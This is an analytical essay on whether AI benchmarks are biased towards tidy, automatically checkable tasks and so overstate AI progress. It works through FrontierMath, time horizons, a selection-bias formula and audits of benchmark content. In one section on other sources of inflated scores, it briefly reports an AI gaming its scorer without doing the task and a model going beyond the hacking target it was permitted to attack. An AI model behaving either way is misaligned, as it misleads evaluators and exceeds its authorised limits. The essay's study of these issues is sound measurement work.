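# Whether AI benchmarks are selected for tractability and so overstate general progress

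## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes two main parts, a test dataset and a metric. The dataset pairs each input with the desired output, and its makers keep it separate from the training data. The metric turns a system's answers into a measure of success, usually a single number, which the makers take to represent something wider, such as reasoning ability or programming skill. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks when it classifies models as posing systemic risk. A consistent bias in scores would therefore mislead regulators as well as customers.

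The error at issue comes from the choice of tasks. Benchmarks favour tractable tasks, meaning those that are self-contained, clearly specified and cheap to score. If AI systems are unusually good at such tasks, their scores will overstate their general ability.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one system from another. For example, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the table accompanying *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model. Saturation is now common. *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), cites a late-October count in which 105 of 295 benchmarks with percentage scores and adequate coverage had a top score above 90%.

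### How fast a hard benchmark can fall

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, known in English as QbitAI, 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would match three correct answers out of 48 private problems. Epoch's page of sample problems suggested at the time that AI might not solve some problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier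 saturated. *FrontierMath Tier 4* (LLM Reference) lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol, from an Epoch run later that month.

The first and last figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed both the problems and the test conditions in between. It found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath collection, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that it corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 43. The original grader may well have rejected some right answers. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch raised the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write on one problem) tenfold in November 2025, then repaired two faulty problems and adjusted the scores in January 2026. The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure, the best across its effort settings. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the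 48 private problems in the original tier, with their solutions.

Even on the far too generous assumption that o4-mini had solved all twelve problems that Epoch later corrected, on top of its three, the corrections would only have raised its score to 15 of the 41 private problems in the new set, or 37%. OpenAI's access does not seem to explain the rise either, at least for the middle of the series. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch held back, a difference that Epoch did not find statistically significant. The larger token budget is harder to dismiss, since the July 2025 models ran without it, but most of the rise is surely real.

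The rise is on a particular kind of problem, though. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 typically did a few weeks of research in their own field and then, as 量子位 describes, compressed the result into one problem that a program could check. The system under test submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and the grader awards one point or none. This format leaves out a good deal of research, such as picking the question and deciding when a result is worth having.

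Tasks that are tractable in the sense of being easy to mark can still be hard to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asked five systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored 0%.

### The argument in steps

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says that most benchmarks use tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", while real workplace tasks connect to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that shift along the way. Sometimes people disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. The claim that benchmarks mislead can be based on this observation.

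1. People who make benchmarks need tractable tasks, because other tasks cost more to write and to mark.
2. The target work, meaning the whole range of tasks about which a score is meant to tell us something, includes many tasks that are not tractable.
3. AI systems succeed more often on tractable tasks than on the others.
4. So benchmark scores overstate how well AI does the target work now.
5. AI systems also improve faster on tractable tasks than on the others.
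6. So rising scores overstate how fast AI is improving at the target work.

The first step has support from test makers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says benchmarks have usually consisted of text-only tasks with easily graded answers that an expert can finish in several hours. It calls this approach obsolete and recommends relaxing one of these requirements, though each benchmark would then take more time and money.

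Steps 3 and 5 have a plausible mechanism. Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, makes this point about coding and mathematics, and contrasts them with work such as choosing a new research direction. Here, a checkable task is one whose result a program or an answer key can mark right or wrong, and a judgement task is one that needs a knowledgeable person to mark it. Automatic marking makes checkable tasks easier both to put into a benchmark and to train on.

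Step 5 does not follow from step 3, however. A pupil who has always been better at arithmetic than at essays may be improving at both at the same pace. Someone can accept that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do today and still use them to measure the speed of progress, and much of the dispute is over whether that is legitimate. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

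### What "general progress" might mean

The claim says that scores run ahead of something, and people who make it do not always have the same thing in mind.

One candidate is average success across paid work, but this depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its own staff's use of AI agents, found that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. The plain average is 46%. For a team that spent 80% of its time on the serving code and split the rest evenly between the other two, the average would be about 31% with the same AI.

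A second candidate is ability on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this by putting a system into small game-like environments it has not seen before. An AI could do well on average across paid work because its training covered most of that work, but do badly on anything new.

The third, often called uplift, is the change in a person's speed or output from having access to AI. It can differ from the other two because a person must still set the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, while METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

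Evidence against one of these does not necessarily count against another. A benchmark might track ability on new tasks fairly well and still be a very poor predictor of output.

### Level gap, growth gap and time horizon

The level gap is the difference at one moment between AI's performance on a benchmark and its performance on the target work. 钛媒体 gives an example from a coding test by Surge AI, which built 60 tasks from real production software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% for functional correctness, which is roughly what ordinary software tests measure, but passed only 41.7% of the tasks overall. One of the 60 shows where such points go. The instruction was to log the full contents of failed payment notifications and report success to the sender anyway. GPT-6 Astra did exactly that, and the code worked. A senior engineer would have objected that payments could vanish from the books and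 that customers' financial details would sit unmasked in the logs. (Surge sells expert evaluation to AI companies, so it has an interest in results like these.)

The growth gap is the difference between how fast the two improve. It is harder to measure because nobody knows whether equal gains in percentage points, such as a rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 85% to 95%, represent equal progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) addressed this by introducing the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need for the task. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and few of those that take a day, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter. Neither figure measures how long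 the model itself runs.

Lee lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although METR's uncertainty range for the latter is 5 to 66 hours. The newest estimates are in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, puts the horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

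Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year an AI's horizon on a benchmark grows from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, while its horizon on ordinary office work grows from 6 minutes to 24, which is two. The growth gap is one doubling a year, and the level gap has widened from tenfold to twentyfold. If the office horizon had reached 48 minutes instead, the level gap would have stayed at tenfold and there would be no growth gap. The office horizon would trail the benchmark horizon by a fixed number of months.

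### Other reasons a score can be too high

Selection for tractability is easy to confuse with three other faults. One is contamination, where test answers or similar material get into the training data. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, call it "basically inevitable" given the size of those datasets. OpenAI suspected it in its own results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on a new one that used only flaws from June to August 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

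Another is cheating on the scorer, where the system earns the mark without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many such cases during METR's evaluation. OpenAI has more recently measured a related behaviour, in which a system goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. On difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did this 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

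Developers can also tune a system, or its harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions), to one particular test. This is a possible concern with Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, though tuning has not been established. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% from a run with its own harness, which changes two settings. The company says the changes better match real-world performance and do not specifically target the test. But the score measures the model and harness together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

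Benchmark makers could in principle fix all three faults by writing fresh problems, keeping them secret, watching for cheating and correcting the harness. None of these measures would remove selection for tractability, because they don't make the tasks any less tidy.

### Two positions, and the evidence that bears on them

One view is that the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work is large and widening, so benchmark trends are misleading about both current ability and the pace of progress. The other view is that the gap is a delay, and later models will do at work what today's models do on benchmarks.

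Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, holds the first view. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also gives the counterargument that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. That argument works only if the workplace horizon doubles as quickly as the benchmark horizon, and in Naam's data it does not. The disagreement is therefore about the growth gap, and a single measurement of the level gap cannot settle it.

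Several kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. The first is theory about why benchmark makers would choose tractable tasks and how much distortion that choice could produce. Content audits compare what benchmarks contain with what people do at work, and they cover SWE-bench, a widely quoted set of repairs to real software projects. An audit can establish the first two steps, but it cannot show that AI does worse on the tasks a benchmark leaves out. Showing that requires an automatic grader and a person to mark the same piece of work, which measures a level gap directly.

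The next test compares progress on checkable tasks with progress on judgement tasks, and is the most direct test of step 5. Other tests use whole workplace projects, where an AI must deliver something a client would accept. Randomised trials measure uplift by giving AI to some workers, or for some tasks, and withholding it from others. The best known, from 2025, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. Company records and surveys cover far more work than any trial, but with much less control over what else was changing. The last test uses forecasts. If scores have been running ahead of general ability, people who used the same trends to predict both benchmark results and real-world outcomes should have erred in different directions.

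## Why selection would occur and how much it could distort scores

Benchmarks can be biased without anyone intending it. Test makers who make sensible decisions about cost and fairness will tend to end up with tractable tasks, and AI developers have their own reasons to train models on the same kind of task.

### How other tasks drop out

A benchmark is useful only if researchers can run it again on the next model and get a comparable number. METR's *Research Update*, which compares automatic and human scoring of AI-written code, describes the advantages of software tests, which are reusable, run quickly and don't need anyone to review the answers. Human markers must be paid every time and may be stricter one month than the next. But a lot of work has no such test. METR's example is documentation, because it is hard to write a program that can tell a good manual from a bad one.

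In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei described what makes a task easy to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to verify. Checking all the facts in an essay, however, may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence that would take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and good test cases do the same for many programming problems.

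Wei lists five useful properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a grader can handle many solutions at once, its verdict closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. He says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years had the first four, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. Most lack the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions still gives a graded score. Wei's claim about popular benchmarks is an impression, and he offers no count, but it fits FrontierMath, which turns weeks of research into one answer that a program can mark.

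When an AI system fails a vague task, the tester cannot tell whether the system was incapable or the instructions were bad. Two competent people might also complete the task differently, and an automatic grader based on one result would reject the other. A careful test maker will therefore rewrite the task until it is clear, or drop it.

METR's study shows how this selection works in practice. The researchers took 18 issues, meaning requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source software projects. They kept only issues for which the original programmer had written tests, then read each one to make sure that it was clear and could be solved without private knowledge. This was easier because people on these projects discuss their work in public. These criteria are reasonable, since an AI that has never seen a crucial email will fail for reasons that have little to do with its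 ability, but plenty of ordinary work depends on that kind of private information. METR warned that issues with many explicit tests may be more clearly scoped than usual, and that programmers write a substantial amount of code without such tests.

Benchmarks leave out long tasks because they are expensive. METR took eligible issues in order, starting with those that had taken people the least time, and the resulting tasks ranged from 20 minutes to four hours. To show that a three-week task can be done, someone has to spend three weeks doing it, and the test maker gets only one item. The same money would pay for thirty half-day tasks, which give a much steadier average.

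How much work these filters exclude is something that audits of benchmark content can measure. The direction is clear enough without them.

### Training on the same kind of task

There is good reason to expect AI to be worse at the tasks that the filters remove, which would distort scores. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this "verifier's law". The program that marks the answers can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

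Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made much the same argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In the 1980s, he says, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could write down exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. The best predictor now is whether an AI can practise the task. To practise, the AI must be able to start again from the beginning and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to score each one. On other tasks, AI has to improve by imitating human examples or generalising from what it did practise. He says this is why AI is improving quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

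A month later he described reinforcement learning on automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the same review, reposted on a personal website as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he explains why he had lost trust in benchmarks. They are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so developers can train on something very close to them, and he thinks that teams in the laboratories inevitably do. Tuning to particular tests is a separate fault from selecting tractable tasks. A developer that avoided anything resembling a known benchmark would still improve its models most on checkable tasks, because those are the tasks this kind of training works on.

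Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence consistent with the mechanism. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also train these models more heavily with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and Epoch's own general index, and all lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

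The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It showed no acceleration even though a program also scores the answers, so checkability was not enough on its own. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, checkability makes a task trainable, but developers still have to decide to train for it. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

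This mechanism could weaken if language models become reliable judges of messy or subjective work. METR points out that developers could then use the models' verdicts as rewards and train on goals that no ordinary program can score. That would reduce the difference in ability, but only if the judges were hard to fool.

### Selection for difficulty

Test makers also choose tasks for being hard, which distorts scores in the opposite direction. A benchmark that current models already saturate is of little use, so test makers are under pressure to keep the tasks those models fail. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute notes that designers know what existing models can do, that developers then optimise against the published benchmarks, and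 that benchmarks saturate and are replaced within months. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) contrasts this with psychological testing, which has no such feedback loop.

Selecting tasks that current models fail makes AI look worse than it is when a benchmark first appears. The effect does not last, because the next generation of models will fail on somewhat different tasks. Some of the original failures were probably also bad luck, and the same model would pass on a second attempt. Scores therefore start unusually low and rise unusually fast, even if AI is improving at a steady pace.

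The two effects do not generally cancel out. Choosing tractable tasks raises scores for as long as AI is better at such tasks, while choosing hard tasks lowers scores by an amount that fades over time. A benchmark could well understate ability at launch and overstate it a year later.

### A formula for the bias

Think of the target work as a large collection of tasks, each weighted by its importance. For each task, let *p* be the probability that the AI succeeds and *s* the chance that the task enters the benchmark. Write E[ ] for an average over the whole collection. The true average success rate is E[*p*]. Since tasks enter in proportion to *s*, the benchmark score will be close to E[*sp*] / E[*s*], provided that the benchmark has a reasonable number of tasks. Subtracting one from the other gives

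benchmark score − true average = E[*sp*] / E[*s*] − E[*p*] = (E[*sp*] − E[*s*] E[*p*]) / E[*s*] = Cov(*s*, *p*) / E[*s*].

The covariance Cov(*s*, *p*) is positive when the tasks most likely to enter the benchmark are also the ones at which the AI does best. The sign is an empirical question. If *s* and *p* were unrelated, even a very narrow benchmark would give an unbiased score. If AI happened to be best at work that no program can mark, such as rewriting a letter in a kinder tone, benchmarks would understate its ability. The argument from Wei and Karpathy gives a reason to expect a positive covariance, because being checkable raises both a task's chance of selection and the AI's success on it.

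Statisticians know the same result from surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from an equation of this form, except that in place of *s* he has a variable that equals 1 for each member of the population in the sample and 0 for everyone else. His version is exact. With a probability in its place the equation is only approximate, as he notes. He then rearranges it into three factors:

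error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, *σ* measures how much the quantity varies across the population, and *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample. From survey data on the 2016 American presidential election, he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, he calculates, reports from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

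Benchmarks cover far less than 1% of the work they stand for, the share of voters in Meng's hypothetical sample, and a smaller *f* makes the same correlation produce a larger bias. Collecting ten times as many tasks in the same way would make a score more precise but would not reduce its bias, because every *s* would go up tenfold, and so would both the covariance and E[*s*].

### A worked example

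Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the target work is tidy tasks, each with a 0.9 chance of entering the benchmark, and 70% is messy tasks, each with a 0.1 chance. The average chance of entry is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Tidy tasks contribute 0.27 of that 0.34, so they make up 79% of the benchmark but only 30% of the work.

| Year | Success on tidy tasks | Success on messy tasks | Benchmark score | True average | Overstatement |
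|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.705 | 0.17 |

The benchmark overstates the AI's ability every year, but it first exaggerates growth and then understates it. Between years 1 and 2, the score rises by 36 points while true ability rises by 26. The following year, the score rises by only 10 points while true ability rises by more than 22. Someone who saw only the scores would think progress had nearly stopped, even though the AI doubled its success rate on most of the work that year.

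With only two kinds of task, the overstatement is the extra weight of tidy tasks in the benchmark (79% minus 30%, or 0.49) times the gap between the two success rates. The gap is 40 points in year 1, 60 in year 2 and 35 in year 3. The benchmark therefore exaggerates growth when the gap widens and understates it when the gap narrows. The gap must eventually narrow if AI keeps improving at messy tasks, because success on tidy tasks cannot exceed 100%. But by then people may well be using a newer benchmark on which scores are still rising quickly.

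The example also shows that scores can be greatly distorted even when Meng's correlation is weak. If the benchmark contained only about one in 2,900 of the tasks in the target work, and tasks kept the same relative chances of being included, the correlation in year 1 between a task's inclusion and the AI's success rate on it would be only 0.02. The score would still be almost double the true success rate.

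If the test maker also selects for difficulty by throwing out every task that the year 1 model solved, and later models can still do everything that earlier ones could, the scores become 0, 0.62 and 0.79. The benchmark understates ability by 22 points at first, then overstates it by 14 and by about 9. Its score rises 62 points in the first year, while true ability rises 26. The filter helps in one way, by raising the share of messy tasks from 21% to 32% because the AI failed them more often, but this is still far short of their 70% share of the work.

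None of this establishes the size of the bias in real benchmarks, which depends on the true shares and the true difference in success rates. Company records of AI use could provide evidence on that difference. But if AI really is several times more likely to succeed on tidy tasks, a bias of 20 or 30 points doesn't require extreme assumptions.

### When a gap amounts to a delay

The same question is easier to follow with time horizons, which have no ceiling. Suppose that the benchmark horizon doubles every *d* months and that the horizon on the target work is always *k* times shorter. If *H*(*t*) is the benchmark horizon in month *t*, then

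*H*(*t*) / *k* = *H*(*t* − *d* × log₂ *k*).

If benchmarks overstate ability at real work by a factor of *k*, and ability doubles every *d* months, then AI's ability at real work today is what benchmarks showed *d* × log₂ *k* months ago. With a doubling time of four months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 3.32 × 4, or about 13 months, and a hundredfold gap means about 27 months. Someone who believes in a hundredfold gap can therefore still expect AI to do at work, in a little over two years, what it does on benchmarks now.

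This depends on *k* staying the same. METR thought it might for the softer parts of programming, such as documentation and code quality. Its reviewers had seen AI agents make decent but incomplete progress on these, and METR thought agents might be improving at them about as fast as at core programming, while still lagging behind. But this was an impression from a single round of tests, which is not enough to establish a trend.

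Suppose instead that the horizon on the target work doubles every seven months while the benchmark horizon doubles every four, starting from the same tenfold gap. After two years the benchmark horizon has doubled six times and the work horizon about three and a half times, so the gap has grown to nearly sixtyfold. The delay is almost 24 months instead of 13, and it lengthens by about five months every year. So even if AI at work is a year behind the benchmarks when someone first measures it, a forecast that it will stay a year behind could be badly wrong.

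Some obstacles do not fit on this scale. A better model may learn to write better documentation, but greater capability does not give it access to a client's files. Where missing context holds AI back, how soon the gap closes depends on what employers connect the AI to.

### Whether all benchmarks measure one general ability

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all the above and still point out that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including very different ones. If the scores all reflect a single general ability, a skewed selection of tasks may track it about as well as a balanced one would.

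The correlations are high. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. Pairs from different subject categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). This agreement motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI can then compare models from periods so far apart that no single benchmark would separate them all. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

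Researchers have also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why many scores move together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, and interprets this to mean that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*, which used the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they are supposed to resemble paid professional work or work with software tools. Zhu tried to predict scores on each of these four from scores on the other eleven benchmarks, using 96 model configurations that had all twelve scores.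 A plain average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, which would not happen if academic and job-like tests measured unrelated abilities.

The result does not settle the matter. Time alone produces much of the agreement, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own correlations. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, and that release timing and model scale alone account for 46% of the variation on the economic benchmarks. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu says withholding all four together would have been a sharper test, but did not run it.

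Even a perfect result on that test would not solve the main problem, because researchers compute the common factor from benchmarks alone. If all the benchmarks leave out vague tasks, long tasks and tasks that need private context, their agreement can't show how well AI does on those tasks. Zhu accepts that both of his tests stay within the leaderboard and don't establish how well the scores predict independently assessed professional work.

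Correlation is also the wrong tool for detecting the two gaps. In the worked example above, the benchmark scores and the true averages have a correlation of 0.96 and put the three years in the same order, but the benchmark overstates the level by up to 30 points and misstates the speed of progress in both periods. High correlations support using benchmarks to judge which of two models is better, but they are little help in judging how good either model is at the target work or how fast that is changing.

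Psychologists also find that people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and Krakauer reports that a single component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation, less than in most of the AI studies. But the case for taking this component seriously in humans rests partly on its ability to predict outcomes outside the tests, such as job performance, educational attainment and health. Zhu's study has no such outside measure. Unlike people, AI models are also products that companies redesign every few months with the tests in view.

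The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He interprets this as specialisation, with newer models improving unevenly. But the last group contains only four models, and he says the change cannot be confirmed statistically. Saturation might explain part of the drop, since scores bunched near the maximum leave little variation to correlate. In Zhu's larger and more recent data, the main factor still explains about 75% of the variation the benchmarks share.

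The disagreement is about why the common factor exists. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it makes them better at everything, presumably including the messy tasks that no benchmark covers. In what it calls a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers work on each one separately, so scores rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay for all of them. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores, but in the contingent one, abilities that nobody measures or trains would benefit little from progress in the rest.

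Epoch AI's analysis of 39 benchmarks is weak evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second, much smaller and only borderline significant, separated models that are good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and Claude models held the top five places on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for individual industries, which would be less necessary if ability carried over freely, though it grants that developers might spend this way even if ability did carry over. It proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the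 first component. Outsiders would find this difficult because they don't know what the models saw in training, and so cannot tell which tasks would be unusual for them.

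## What benchmarks contain compared with the work people do

Content audits help to estimate the *s* in the formula for the bias, the chance that a given kind of task enters a benchmark.

### Which jobs benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with O*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in 1,016 occupations. Agent benchmarks have an AI act over many steps in an interactive setting such as a web browser or a code project.

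The researchers first built two trees from O*NET. One runs from 23 job families through occupations to individual tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other runs from four broad kinds of activity to 41 specific ones, such as getting information. Some benchmarks contain thousands of near-identical tasks, so the researchers took samples, which left 10,288 tasks to map. They then gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and had it pick every branch that applied. They weighted the job families using government figures on employment and pay.

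The tasks fell overwhelmingly in the computer and mathematical family, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other families got very little attention, even where people do most of the work on a computer:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

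Benchmark tasks also clustered on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by the activity's importance to it. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The labels are reasonably reliable. Agreement with human annotators was about 90% on 90 examples according to the main text, and 92% and 93% according to the appendix, which describes a different sampling scheme. Errors on that scale could badly distort a figure as small as 0.3%, but they are unlikely to hide many legal tasks. A more important limitation is that the study left out single-step benchmarks, such as exam questions, which Wang and colleagues say cover many of the neglected fields well.

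They conclude that the pattern reflects "methodological convenience", because benchmark makers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. This is plausible, but they did not measure how easy each field's work is to check. People who build AI also know programming best, can find millions of programming tasks in public, and sell coding tools, any of which could skew a benchmark towards programming.

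Employment may also be the wrong standard for judging what benchmarks contain. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations between people and AI, points out that hand-crafted occupational benchmarks may not match how people use AI. Programming's small share of the labour market doesn't matter to a company choosing a coding assistant, but the skew in benchmarks does matter when someone uses the same scores to draw conclusions about the economy or about AI in general.

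Benchmarks organised by occupation can also leave out most of the occupation's work activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists, based on 114 test items that covered two of the ten relevant work activities in O*NET. The score for market research analysts was 0.93, based on 13 items that covered one of eleven activities. Someone who saw only the job title and the score could easily think that AI can do most of an economist's work.

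### Checkability as a condition of entry

Some benchmarks explicitly exclude tasks that need judgement to grade. One is Terminal-Bench, which tests AI on work done by typing commands into a computer. Ivan Bercovich, who reviews tasks for it, writes in *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) that a program must be almost guaranteed to catch errors and accept correct solutions. The task description must be so complete that two experts could each write a checker from it, and any solution that passed one would pass the other. He also writes "Reject tasks where grading is subjective", and gives the example of a request to make a game more fun.

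Bercovich also wants every task to be something a professional would recognise as part of their job, which rules out puzzles. This makes the benchmark more realistic, but it still covers only the part of the job that a program can mark.

His earlier guide, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), describes a task he built in which the AI had two hours to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The task was left out of the official first version of the benchmark because it took too long to run. The rules for the third version allow a language model as judge only in rare cases, where the task's author can show that it essentially never makes a mistake. Bercovich says that benchmark makers who want credibility and a busy leaderboard "benefit from making our tasks tractable".

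OfficeQA Pro tests whether AI can find and combine figures in old US Treasury bulletins. Like FrontierMath, it pairs each question with a verifiable answer.

Covering more occupations would not remove this filter. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) uses tasks designed to represent skills that many occupations share, including writing and design, but each task still comes with a program to check the result. Such a benchmark could closely match the labour market's mix of fields and still leave out the parts of each job that need a person to assess them.

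### When the score covers less than the task

Even when a benchmark includes a task, it may grade only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the work product, which is what the next person or system needs to receive, from the evaluated result, which is the part the grader checks. The paper calls the difference an evaluation gap only if the unchecked part is required by the task's instructions or covered by the benchmark's stated claims. For example, if a grant office would want a sign-off that the benchmark never mentions, the benchmark's scores are still valid for what it claims to test.

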